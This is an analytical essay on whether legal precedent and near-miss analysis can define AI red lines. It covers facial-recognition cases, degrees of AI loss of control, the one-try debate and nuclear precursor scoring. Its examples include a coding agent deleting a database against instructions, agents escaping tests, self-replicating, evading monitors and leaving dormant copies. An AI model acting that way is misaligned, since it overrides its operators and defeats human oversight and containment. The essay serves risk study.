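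Visibility and attribution depend more on the facts. In Cardiff the police announced their deployments on social media, put notices on their vans and handed out cards, and nobody disputed who was running the cameras. Clearview gathers images that another organisation uses to find someone, which is why much of the litigation has been about whether Clearview is responsible for its clients' monitoring. With Grok, both were easy to establish because the images circulated publicly and came from a named product.

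The harm in these cases was often irreparable. Nobody can take back a fake sexual image that thousands of people have copied. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said of the new ban that removing content after the harm is done is nowhere near enough, according to the Romanian news report *Regulamentul UE privind inteligența artificială interzice aplicațiile de „nudificare” neconsensuală*. Nor can a court return the hours that someone spent in a cell. Big Brother Watch (2026) describes the case of Alvi Choudhury, whom police held for ten hours over a crime in a city he had never visited, after facial recognition confused him with another man.

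These cases improved the law, though that is no comfort to the people concerned. The courts were never in danger. Far larger failures have not endangered them either. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud, ruining many of them, and the scandal brought down the government in January 2021. Parliament held an inquiry and the courts went on hearing cases.

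The bans are still urgent even though the courts survive a breach. If a use is bound to hurt people, there is little reason to wait for a hundred victims to define it more precisely. Cases make it possible to correct a badly drafted ban, so adopting one early is safer.

### Where the contrast weakens

Courts learn only from violations that somebody discovers, and the Glukhin case nearly failed for lack of proof that the police had used facial recognition. Russian law did not require them to record its use or tell Glukhin about it. The European Court of Human Rights inferred it from how quickly the police had found him, for which it saw no other explanation, and from the government's failure to deny it. Someone whom the police followed for months without making an arrest would have had much less evidence to bring to court.

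Other uses come to light by accident. Cushing and Masnick report in *clearview* that in July 2026 a leaked document revealed the range of surveillance tools available to US immigration officers, including facial recognition apps. So the case law is probably most informative about the police forces that are most open about what they do. Bridges's case concerned cameras that the police had advertised, and the judges noted that covert surveillance would have raised separate legal issues.

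Some disputes also settle before a court rules on them. In the United States, people whose photographs Clearview had collected agreed to settle their claims, but an appeals court rejected the deal, partly because of its "meager" benefits, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift*. The settlement would have ended those claims without a judgment on whether the company broke the law.

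A more serious limit is that some human-rights violations weaken the courts themselves. Digital Watch's *ECtHR ruled that intrusive facial recognition technology violates freedom of expression* explains that the Strasbourg judges could hear Glukhin's case only because the events happened before Russia left the European Convention. A protester whom the Moscow police identify with facial recognition today cannot take the case there. Facial recognition did not cause Russia's departure, but it helps a government that no longer answers to that court find its opponents.

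Campaigners such as Bridges and Carlo, and protesters such as Glukhin, often bring these cases. If a government used AI surveillance to identify and jail its critics, their lawyers and any judge who sided with them, there might soon be nobody left in the country to bring a claim or rule on it fairly. The breach could then be unrecoverable for that country for a long time, even if foreign courts, or its own courts under a later government, eventually judged what had happened, as courts have judged mass atrocities.

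So human-rights bans and catastrophic red lines overlap somewhat. But this kind of repression usually builds up over years through many smaller acts, such as putting peaceful protesters on a watchlist, and a court can forbid those acts while it is still independent.

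## Which breaches would be unrecoverable, and how many cases could come first?

Repression can leave a country without courts able to judge it, but a breach is fully unrecoverable only if nobody elsewhere or later can judge it either. Human-rights violations seldom come close to that, so the main candidates are loss of control and mass killing.

### Degrees of lost control

The definition of loss of control given earlier, under which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, matches the one in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review that Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries. The 2025 edition used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that this left it unclear whether a very difficult recovery counted. The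 new wording covers both extremely costly and impossible recoveries, but a breach can produce a precedent only if recovery is possible.

According to Bengio and colleagues, loss of control requires an AI system that can undermine human control, tends to use that ability, and has the opportunity. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Some consider human extinction plausible. Others think AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

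To find out what writers mean by loss of control, Stix and colleagues went through 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies. They found forty scenarios that fitted at least one of four prominent definitions. Twelve of these gave enough detail for them to estimate the economic damage, which ranged from $30 billion to $550 trillion. They distinguish three degrees:

- A Deviation does limited harm, and people can stop it easily. One example is a coding agent that wiped a company's database after someone had told it to change nothing.
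- Bounded loss of control does great damage and is hard to contain, but people eventually manage it. In one such scenario an AI system locks administrators out of critical systems, hospitals and ports slow to a crawl, and people pull the systems offline.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and affects all of humanity. The main example is extinction.

Eight of the twelve scenarios were Bounded, four were Strict, and none was a Deviation, which Stix and colleagues limit to damage below about $1.4 billion. These counts reflect what people have written about, so they don't indicate how often each outcome would occur. Stix and colleagues note that extinction is easier to price than messier outcomes, which may have inflated its share of the scenarios.

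Their graph is also less useful for the question of precedent because it cannot distinguish a modest breach that nobody can reverse from an equally expensive one that ends within a day. They wanted to measure how hard a harm is to stop separately from how severe it is, but the scenarios had so little information about stopping it that they used the same dollar estimate for both.

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) starts from the 2026 definition and plans differently for cases where recovery is extremely costly and cases where it is impossible. If recovery is extremely costly, governments need a plan for containing the AI system and removing the threat. If recovery is impossible, no response plan can help, so governments have to prevent the situation from arising. He adds that recovery could be impossible even without extinction, because people could live on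 indefinitely under a dystopia or with no influence over their own future. Survivors might be sure which red line the AI system had crossed, but the breach would still be unrecoverable because they could not enforce a judgment.

The other half of the definition doesn't guarantee a working court either. For the most severe containable incidents, Gruetzemacher's plan includes shutting down power and industrial production, and accepting catastrophic collateral damage to prevent something worse. He warns that the loss of power could threaten life support for billions of people. Humanity could therefore regain control of its AI systems but lose many of its governments in the process. An AI system that had resisted containment might also leave dormant copies of itself on other devices, so investigators could not be sure that the incident was over.

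Whether a breach is unrecoverable depends partly on preparation. Gruetzemacher argues that security engineering can make recovery possible, though extremely costly, in some cases where it would otherwise be impossible. For instance, hardware could require cryptographic authorisation before autonomous machines act, and people could keep physical switches for shutting down energy infrastructure. Nobody has tested such measures against an AI system capable of taking over. If they work, more of the possible breaches become survivable, which makes it more feasible to learn red lines from precedent.

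### Mass killing and the courts that outlast it

Some of the worst atrocities have taught the law a great deal.

In 1899 a group of states meeting in The Hague agreed not to use projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres, German troops opened thousands of cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry it to the Allied trenches. Germany could argue that the agreement did not cover the attack because the gas had not come from projectiles. Gas had killed roughly 90,000 people by the end of the war. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 covered cylinders too, by prohibiting the use in war of poisonous gases and "all analogous liquids, materials or devices". It did not ban making or storing gas, and many states reserved the right to retaliate with it, but the first case had shown the drafters that a rule covering only projectiles was too narrow.

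The Genocide Convention followed the Nazi murder of about six million Jews. States adopted it in 1948 and defined genocide as certain acts committed with the intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. An international court first convicted someone of genocide fifty years later, in September 1998, when the UN's tribunal for Rwanda found Jean-Paul Akayesu, the mayor of Taba, guilty for his part in the 1994 killing of the Tutsi. Although states had written the definition with great care, the judges still had to settle how it applied. They had to decide whether the Tutsi were a protected group, since the Tutsi shared a language and religion with the Hutu majority. They also ruled that a court can infer intent from the circumstances and that rape can be an act of genocide, although the Convention does not mention rape.

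The killers in Rwanda's 1994 genocide murdered many of the country's judges and lawyers. The UN Security Council set up a tribunal for the genocide, which sat in Tanzania. A breach can wreck one country's legal system and still produce a precedent, as long as functioning institutions elsewhere have the authority to judge it.

Like these atrocities, many AI-enabled attacks would leave people able to investigate them. A nerve agent made with an AI system's help would disperse and leave most of the country unharmed. After the Aum Shinrikyo cult released sarin on the Tokyo underground in 1995, Japanese courts tried and convicted the people responsible. An attack on one country's hospitals or water supply would leave other countries able to investigate, even if it killed far more people.

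A pathogen is different because it reproduces and crosses borders, so there may be no unaffected place from which to judge. Covid-19 killed millions of people, but courts kept working by moving hearings online. A much deadlier engineered virus, or several released at once, might overwhelm institutions everywhere. Both engineered pandemics among the twelve scenarios were classed as Bounded, which means only that people eventually contain them. Whether Covid escaped from a laboratory is still disputed, so even a survivable pandemic may end without a finding about who did what.

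War also fits both categories. Stix and colleagues class an AI system provoking two countries into bombing each other as Bounded loss of control, because the damage would probably stay within a region. They class a nuclear winter with a prolonged collapse of agriculture as existential catastrophe. An AI-provoked war could lead from the first to the second, and in its opening days people would not know which kind of breach they were dealing with.

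A mass-casualty attack is unrecoverable only if it disables institutions in every country for a long time, which is a demanding condition. Step 3 of the argument, that the first clear breach may be unrecoverable, is therefore weaker for chemical attacks and most cyberattacks than for loss of control. Engineered pandemics fall in between.

### An illustrative calculation

The number of cases people could expect to learn from depends on how often a breach is unrecoverable. Suppose every clear breach of a red line has the same probability, *q*, of being unrecoverable, and breaches continue until one is. The chance that the first *n* are all survivable is (1−*q*)ⁿ. Adding up these chances for *n* = 1, 2, 3 and so on gives the average number of survivable breaches before the unrecoverable one, (1−*q*)/*q*.

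The values of *q* below are invented for illustration. The last column uses 65 cases because, in the earlier example, it took roughly that many randomly placed cases to narrow the uncertain part of a line to 3 points out of 100.

| *q* | Average number of survivable breaches first | Chance of at least 5 | Chance of at least 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 | 95% | 52% |
| 0.1 | 9 | 59% | 0.1% |
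| 0.5 | 1 | 3% | practically zero |

The averages make the outlook seem better than it is, because a few very long runs pull them up. When *q* is 0.1, the average is nine cases, but the chance of getting at least nine is only 39 per cent, and the chance of getting none is 10 per cent.

In the table, at a *q* of 0.01, which favours waiting, a society that waits for five cases runs a 5 per cent risk of an unrecoverable breach along the way. If it waits for 65, the risk is 48 per cent, which few people would accept to get a clearer definition.

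Nobody knows the real value of *q*. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, put the historical rate of catastrophic loss-of-control events at zero, so there is no record from which to estimate the share that would be unrecoverable. Engineers have estimated the chances of other disasters without such a record. The 1975 Reactor Safety Study, for example, broke a nuclear accident down into smaller failures, gave each a probability and combined them. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, explain that this method assumes people can identify in advance how a system might fail, which they cannot yet do for general-purpose AI.

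There is also no good reason to think that *q* is constant. Suppose it starts at 0.01 and doubles with each breach because AI systems keep getting more capable. The average number of survivable breaches falls from 99 to about 5, and the eighth breach is certain to be unrecoverable if the first seven were not. The cases would also come from systems weaker than those for which the line would matter most.

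If *q* starts at 0.1 and halves each time because people fix what went wrong, the chance that an unrecoverable breach ever happens is only about 19 per cent, however long the series continues. So a lot depends on whether safeguards improve faster than AI systems become more dangerous.

*q* might instead be constant but unknown. Someone who thinks 0.01 and 0.5 equally likely, and then sees five survivable breaches, should be about 97 per cent confident in the lower figure. Small incidents can therefore justify some reassurance, but only if the sixth breach has the same *q* as the first five, which is the main point in dispute.

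The value of *q* also depends on where lawmakers draw the line. If they ban the mere ability to self-replicate, many trivial events count as breaches and *q* is low. But catastrophic breaches are as likely as before, and the extra cases mostly teach people about the trivial ones.

### Is there only one try?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think that *q* will at some point be close to 1. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) divides AI development into the time before an AI system could kill everyone and the time after. Engineers can experiment, fail and try again until that point. Once a system could kill everyone, it must never try, because it would succeed. Everything engineers learned earlier therefore has to work the first time, under conditions they have never faced.

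Space probes have a similar problem. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* describes the Mars Observer, an $813 million spacecraft that NASA lost contact with three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that a leaking valve let fuel and oxidiser vapours collect in the feed lines during the eleven-month flight, and they exploded when the engine restarted. NASA couldn't send anyone to fix the valve, but it could work out what had probably gone wrong and apply the lesson to later probes. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody would be left to do this after humans lost control of a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human.

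*Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the companion website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, predicts smaller incidents and says some have already happened, but argues that they are unlikely to be clear warnings. An AI system a tenth of the way to superintelligence would occasionally try to escape in an artificial test, rather than destroy a tenth of the planet, and people could say it was only playing a role. By the time systems tried harder, escape attempts would no longer be news.

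Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that AI companies can learn from their failures as NASA did. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 on the ground in 1967, engineers traced the probable cause to worn wiring near a leaky coolant line, and six of the seven later missions that set out to land on the Moon succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares say that AI developers instead retrain a misbehaving system until the misbehaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what caused it.

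This objection is a smaller problem for precedent than for engineering. A court can convict a thief without knowing how the brain produces theft, and a tribunal could rule that an agent's conduct crossed a red line without knowing what happened inside the model. But people would need to know the cause to predict whether a more capable system would do the same thing.

Yudkowsky and Soares think that if a disaster did come first, it would probably involve a much weaker system, and people might draw the wrong lesson from it. In their example, a terrorist uses AI to make a devastating bioweapon. AI companies could respond that the danger is bad people with AI, and that the companies must hurry to build better defences against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the system into helping, they could say that a more intelligent one would not have been fooled. Schauer's worry that a striking first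 case can mislead lawmakers applies here on a much larger scale.

*Warning shots for AI existential risk* counts a warning shot as successful only if it leads to effective action. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that Covid failed a similar test. To them, even the possibility that the virus came from a laboratory seemed reason enough to ban the riskiest research on making viruses more dangerous, yet in August 2025 they found this work continuing largely unrestricted around the world. Their comparison is better evidence about political will than about precedent, since many scientists already knew which experiments worried them.

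The main reply to the one-try argument accepts that the two periods differ but questions how much the difference matters. In an exchange quoted in *A non review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, one critic says that the period when mistakes are survivable may resemble the later one "in the relevant respects", just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia. On this view, Yudkowsky and Soares have to show that what works in the first period is likely to fail in the second. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* accepts that an AI takeover is plausible but rejects Yudkowsky's confidence, which it puts at more than 98 per cent. A December 2025 review in Lawfare called the central thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares's book unproven and said the book left three questions open, including what happens before the first superhuman AI system.

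Joe Carlsmith's *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* ties the first critical try to the first moment, if there is one, when AI systems have a "decisive strategic advantage", roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans if they tried. A single AI agent might have this advantage alone, or many AI systems might have it only together. Those systems might coordinate, or each might grab power over a long period, in which case people might see the early attempts and respond.

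Carlsmith's definition concerns an ability to take over, which AI systems may never use. Courts would have no takeover to examine if systems never used it, and no court could examine one that succeeded. Once systems have this ability, *q* is close to 1 for any serious takeover attempt, almost by definition, so all the survivable attempts have to come earlier.

The critics may well be right that there will be many small failures. Companies are deploying weaker agents on a huge scale, and it would be surprising if none crossed a line in a way people could examine. These failures would add precedents and probably help people design safeguards. But as with rulings on agents that people could switch off, having more precedents would not show that they apply to an agent that could defeat attempts to stop it. Critics therefore need evidence that the cases are similar, as well as evidence that there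 will be many.

### When no breach ever appears

Both sides of that dispute expect a breach at some point. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose control without one. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI systems take over more of these roles, companies and states have less reason to respond to what people want. The changes can reinforce one another, for example when businesses that no longer need many workers use their wealth to obtain laws that suit them. Eventually people might be unable to change course, even though no AI system had rebelled and no company had broken a rule.

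Bengio and colleagues discuss a similar idea as "passive" loss of control, in which people depend too heavily on AI for decisions and other important functions. They cite some evidence of small-scale dependence. In one clinical study, doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6 per cent lower after several months of using AI assistance. In an experiment with 2,784 people, participants were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when doing so took extra effort. These effects are much less serious than a society losing control of its future, and Bengio and colleagues call the idea that they could lead to it "highly speculative".

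If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the formula for the number of survivable cases does not apply, because it counts clear breaches and gradual disempowerment would involve none. The repression described earlier was also gradual, but each step harmed somebody who could go to court, such as a protester on a watchlist. Most steps towards gradual disempowerment would benefit the people who take them. A clinic that buys diagnostic software gets faster results, and a judge ruling on that purchase alone would find nothing wrong with it.

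Something similar could happen inside an AI company. Carlucci and colleagues used public documents to reconstruct how a typical developer controls the AI agents that write its code. Reviewers check individual changes, but the documents do not identify who is responsible for the security policies that the checks enforce, so those policies could loosen gradually without anyone noticing the total effect. The documents also name someone who can temporarily widen an agent's deployment before an audit, but nobody with the matching power to narrow it. Companies may have such people and not disclose them. Carlucci and colleagues note that several standard methods of accident analysis look for a clear triggering event, which gradual loss of control may not have. Courts have the same limitation because a case normally starts with something that happened to someone.

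Judges can still rule on some of the smaller questions. EU data protection law restricts significant decisions about people that rest solely on automated processing. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. More rulings of this kind could clarify when a person is entitled to a human decision, but not how much of an economy can run without people before people lose their influence over it.

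Gruetzemacher classes gradual disempowerment as accidental loss of control, and he wants automatic circuit breakers for accidental cases, like those that halt trading on a stock exchange when prices fall by a set percentage. It is hard to say what measurement would trip the breaker for gradual disempowerment, or who would by then be willing to act on it. Stix and colleagues acknowledge the same difficulty for loss of control in general, which they call a "creeping problem" because people may be unable to identify when they lost control.

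### Learning by asking someone who knows

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the World Economic Forum paper on red lines, has also studied mathematically how to learn in settings where a mistake may be final. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) observe that most learning algorithms essentially try everything and see what works, which is acceptable only if every mistake is recoverable. In their model, the learner can also ask a mentor for help.

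In each round the learner faces a situation and either chooses an action or asks the mentor, who shows it what they would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues count any irreparable harm as a catastrophe, including a serious medical error. The learner's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of these probabilities, so small risks build up. A learner that is 99.9 per cent safe in each round has a 37 per cent chance of getting through a thousand rounds. The learner's "regret" is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus its own.

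The learner never observes the probabilities. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that it might sometimes notice a close call, but they assume all its information comes from the mentor. They want the learner to become nearly as safe as the mentor while asking for help in a shrinking share of rounds.

They first show that this is impossible in general. The proof represents situations as numbers between 0 and 1 and divides that range into sections. In each section, one of two actions is completely safe and the other is slightly risky, and knowing which is safe in one section reveals nothing about the others. A learner that rarely asks gets no answer for most sections and has to guess.

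Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million rounds, and the learner asks the mentor 1,000 times. With the steepest risk the construction uses, each wrong guess carries an average risk of catastrophe of about 1 in 40,000. But the learner makes roughly 450,000 wrong guesses, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is about 1 in 77,000, compared with 100 per cent for the mentor. As the number of rounds grows, any learner that asks in a share of rounds that shrinks toward zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case.

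In the second, positive result, Plaut and colleagues describe an algorithm whose regret and rate of asking its mentor both shrink towards zero over time. It keeps a set of candidate policies and gives more weight to those that have agreed with the mentor so far. It asks occasionally at random, and whenever its planned action has no close precedent, meaning a similar situation in which the mentor took that action.

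The guarantee rests on three main assumptions. The first, which Plaut and colleagues call local generalisation, is that if the mentor's action was right in one situation, it is nearly as good in a similar one, with a loss at most proportional to the distance between the two. The second is that the mentor's way of deciding comes from a known family of policies that is simple enough to learn. If the family is so rich that it can fit any sequence of answers, past answers never rule anything out. The third is that the mentor is safe, which matters because the algorithm is only guaranteed to do almost as well as the mentor.

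Even then, the improvement can be slow. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the upper limit on the number of questions in a million rounds is about 100,000 if one number describes each situation, and about 720,000 if describing it takes ten numbers. The algorithm may need fewer, but a regulator dealing with complicated AI systems should not expect to stop asking questions soon.

Plaut and colleagues wrote about algorithms, so applying their work to institutions is an analogy. Their result still counts against a simple reading of step 2, because their learner can avoid breaches without ever having seen one. But it can do this only by learning from a mentor who already knows what is safe, and the model does not cover how the mentor learned it.

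Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with their critics about something very close to local generalisation. If AI systems that could take over differ sharply from all earlier ones, an answer that was safe for the earlier systems may be disastrous for the later ones. The comparison with a machine that still works in Australia implies that the change is small enough for the old answers to hold. The theorem can't settle this disagreement because it assumes local generalisation.

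The model also assumes a single learner that always asks when its algorithm requires it, and a mentor who answers at once. In reality, several companies compete, getting an answer may take months, and one company that doesn't ask can cause the catastrophe for everyone. The closest equivalent is prior approval, which lets developers act freely in familiar territory but requires permission for anything unfamiliar. A regulator would have to enforce the duty to ask and define "unfamiliar", which in the model is a measured distance.

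Toxicologists and biosecurity specialists are good mentors for preventing AI-enabled mass killing because they already know which information would help an attacker. A developer can have them review the unusual requests its system receives. For loss of control, many people can judge whether today's agents have exceeded their instructions, but nobody has experience of safely supervising an AI system that could defeat its supervisors. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid an application if it has no mentor who is almost always safe.

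## Can near misses stand in for breaches?

The learner in Plaut and colleagues' model learns nothing from near misses. People who run dangerous systems notice near misses fairly often and try to learn from them, because disasters are too rare and too destructive to rely on for lessons.

March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991), in *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer*, studied how organisations learn when they have few events to study. An organisation can learn more from each event by recording it in more detail and interpreting it in more ways. It can also treat events that did not happen as a kind of experience. An airline can study its pilots' near-collisions, which March and colleagues call near-histories. An army can simulate a war that never began, which is a hypothetical history.

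Near misses are ambiguous, because a pilot who swerves in time shows both that collisions are a real danger and that pilots can avoid them. March and colleagues describe organisations as balancing the need for their members to agree on an interpretation of such events against the need for that interpretation to be correct. An airline that blames every near-collision on careless pilots will train all its crews consistently, but its explanation will be wrong if the real cause is a badly placed instrument.

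Precedent is mainly a way of getting agreement. A ruling gives every developer the same answer even if the tribunal misunderstood what happened. Later cases tend to expose such misunderstandings of ordinary breaches. But in a near miss, the tribunal must also judge what would have happened next, and later events may never show whether it was right.

### How the NRC scores a near miss

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, has the most developed method for making that judgement. In 1978 a committee that had reviewed the Reactor Safety Study recommended applying the study's methods to real events as they occurred. The next year part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island, and the NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme.

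According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), plant owners have to report certain events, and a contractor checks 100 to 200 of these reports a year against fixed criteria, discarding about 85 per cent. For the rest, an analyst starts from a computer model of the plant. The model contains event trees, diagrams that begin with a fault such as a burst pipe and branch at each safeguard, depending on whether it works. Some branches end in core damage.

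The analyst then changes the model to match the event. If the plant lost outside power, the analyst sets the probability of that fault to 1. Equipment that had failed also gets a failure probability of 1, and the remaining safeguards keep their usual failure rates. The result is a conditional probability of core damage, the chance that the core would have been damaged given everything that had already gone wrong. In 1996, for example, a transformer fault cut off outside power at the Catawba plant in South Carolina, and one set of emergency circuits had no power for nearly two and a half hours. The NRC put the conditional probability at 2 in 1,000.

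When equipment is broken but nothing happens that would require it, the analyst calculates how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted.

An event at a nuclear plant counts as a precursor if its estimated probability of leading to core damage is at least 1 in a million. A precursor is "important" at 1 in 10,000 and "significant" at 1 in 1,000, and the NRC reports significant precursors to Congress. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors*, analysts evaluated 63,005 events and conditions for the years 1969 to 2005. Of these, 262 met the lowest threshold, 26 reached 1 in 1,000, and three reached 1 in 10.

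### The hole at Davis-Besse

The latest significant precursor on the NRC's 2024 list is from Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio. In early 2002, a cracked nozzle in the lid of the reactor vessel came loose while workers were repairing it. The crack had probably been leaking for six to eight years, and acid in the cooling water had eaten a cavity through the steel around the nozzle. Only a thin stainless-steel lining was holding in the reactor's coolant over an area of about 100 square centimetres. Congress's audit office, GAO (2004), called this the most serious safety issue for the country's commercial nuclear industry since Three Mile Island.

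Later that year the owner found two more faults in the emergency system, which was designed to collect spilled water in a sump and pump it back if the reactor lost its coolant. Loose paint and other debris could have blocked the sump, and debris in the water could have wrecked the high-pressure pumps.

The NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) combined all of this for the year before the discovery. The most dangerous sequence had three parts:

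- The analysts put the chance of a large loss of coolant that year at 0.03, compared with 5 in a million for a sound reactor.
- If that happened, the sump would fail with a probability of 0.2.
- If the sump failed, the operators would be unable to recover with a probability of 0.8.

Multiplying these gives 0.0048, close to the 0.0044 that the NRC's software calculated for this sequence. Adding the others brought the total probability of core damage to about 0.006. Even if the core had been damaged, the concrete containment building might still have kept the radioactive material in, as NRC (2004) noted when it published the preliminary result.

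With a normal sump and pumps, the damaged lid alone would have raised the risk by about 6 in 10,000. At a plant with a sound lid, the sump and pump faults would each have added only a few in a million. Together the faults were about ten times as dangerous as the lid alone, because the damaged lid made the plant much more likely to need emergency cooling and the debris made that cooling much more likely to fail.

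People at the plant had made a similar mistake for years by looking at each problem separately. In 1999 they had to clean the containment air coolers nine times, after several years without needing to. The owner later admitted that staff had recognised the various problems, but "no collective significance was recognised" (quoted in Nuclear Engineering International). A tribunal that judges incidents one at a time could easily make the same mistake.

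### Ten quiet passes

The same arithmetic works for a hypothetical AI case. Suppose an AI agent escapes its test environment and starts renting servers to copy itself onto. Two safeguards remain. An automatic monitor misses such behaviour with a probability of 0.2, and the cloud provider's identity check fails with a probability of 0.05. If the two are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01. On the NRC's scale, that would be ten times the threshold for a significant precursor.

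The chance that ten such events all pass without a disaster is 0.99 to the power of 10, or about 90 per cent. Someone who counted only disasters would then see none and might conclude that the safeguards were excellent. If the true risk per event were 1 in 1,000, the chance would be 99 per cent, so ten events without a disaster barely distinguish between a danger and one ten times smaller. After a hundred events, the chance of at least one disaster would be 63 per cent at the higher risk and about 10 per cent at the lower one. Precursor analysis can give a warning after the first event, provided the estimates of 0.2 and 0.05 are right.

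Whether the safeguards fail independently matters as much as the numbers do. Suppose whatever defeats the monitor also tends to defeat the identity check, so that the check fails half the time when the monitor has failed. The chance of disaster is then 0.1 per event, and the chance of ten events passing without disaster is only 35 per cent.

### Where the numbers come from

To estimate the chance that the lid at Davis-Besse would burst, the NRC used specialists' judgments of how large the cavity had been a year earlier and how long it had been growing. Analysts combined these judgments with models of how cracks and corrosion spread, then compared the results with the known strength of the metal. The estimate for the pumps came from laboratory tests, in which pumps failed quickly when the water contained even small amounts of fibre.

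The sump estimate was the weakest. The 1975 Reactor Safety Study put the chance of a blocked sump at 1 in a million, with little explanation, and later models used 1 in 20,000. After newer research, which relied on expert judgement, the NRC chose 1 in 5 for a large leak at Davis-Besse. The estimate rose 4,000-fold even though the industry had been running and studying reactors for decades.

When the analysts varied their main assumptions, the plausible results ranged from about 2 in 1,000 to 3 in 100, all above the threshold for a significant precursor. The NRC could therefore classify the event without knowing the exact risk.

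AI regulators would have trouble getting even a range that narrow. American reactors are similar enough for analysts to pool their findings, and the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) explains that the programme's main purpose has been to estimate risk across all the plants, not at any one of them. AI companies replace their models so often that a failure rate measured on one may not apply to the next.

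Another difficulty is that an AI agent, unlike a pump, may look for ways around a safeguard. If an agent can tell when a monitor is weak, the monitor's failure rate in ordinary use is a poor guide to how it would perform when the agent tried to avoid it. Safeguards would also be more likely to fail together, because an agent that can get past one is more likely to be able to get past the others. Analysts of terrorism face the same problem with human attackers.

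People need to identify the branches of an event tree before they can assign probabilities to them. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) reports that, as of September 2025, frontier AI companies did not describe in detail any structured method for identifying hazards. They mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts. A list produced this way could easily omit an important branch.

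The tree also needs an end point. NRC analysts stop at core damage, a physical condition that engineers can define, so they don't have to predict how many people would die. For loss of control, regulators might choose something similarly concrete, such as an agent running on servers that its developer can't reach. This would make the calculation easier, although someone would still have to estimate how often that condition leads to something worse.

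### People often grow bolder

Even a good estimate helps only if people act on it. The space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986 after a rubber seal called an O-ring failed, and Columbia broke up in 2003 after a piece of insulating foam damaged its wing. Engineers had seen damaged O-rings and foam strikes on earlier flights, all of which returned safely. *Lessons Learned Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* describes these as obvious signs of trouble in hindsight, but considers the Davis-Besse cavity closer to a first of its kind.

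Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, tested whether people mistake near misses for successes. They asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager in a fictional space mission. Some read that the manager's decisions had led to success, some to a near miss and some to failure. Participants rated the manager similarly after a near miss and a success, but significantly differently after a failure. Since luck separated the near miss from the failure, the difference in ratings largely reflected luck.

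In a second set of studies, participants chose between a safer and a riskier option, such as when deciding whether to drive a simulated Mars rover through bad weather. In one experiment, everyone saw data on how often the equipment failed, but only one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group was more likely to take the risk.

Dillon and Tinsley considered whether these participants were sensibly updating their estimates. They concluded that the danger felt smaller to the participants, who had not necessarily lowered the probability they assigned to a failure. They suggest that people sense danger by association but estimate probability by following rules, so the feeling can change while the estimate stays the same.

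Treating a safe outcome as evidence of safety is clearly an error when people know the odds, as with a fair coin that comes up heads five times in a row. But in most real near misses nobody knows the odds, and then a safe outcome is some evidence of safety. Suppose an engineer thinks a safeguard fails either 10 or 50 per cent of the time and considers the two equally likely, which gives an average of 30 per cent. If the safeguard then holds once, the engineer should lower that estimate to about 24 per cent. It would be reasonable to feel somewhat safer, but a 24 per cent chance of failure is still too high to feel safe.

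The engineer should also consider that the safeguard was needed at all. If nobody had expected an agent to try to copy itself, the attempt should raise the estimated risk, even if the successful block should lower it a little. In precursor analysis, analysts keep these two pieces of evidence apart by making one estimate of how often the dangerous situation arises and another of how often the remaining safeguards fail. People who remember only that it ended well tend to merge the two.

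How someone describes a near miss also matters. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) defines near misses as events that could well have ended in disaster but by chance did not. Participants considered hazards such as evacuating a house before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the next danger and took fewer precautions. When people could see it as a disaster that almost happened, the effect reversed and they took more precautions. The pattern appeared in groups with different amounts of real experience with the hazards.

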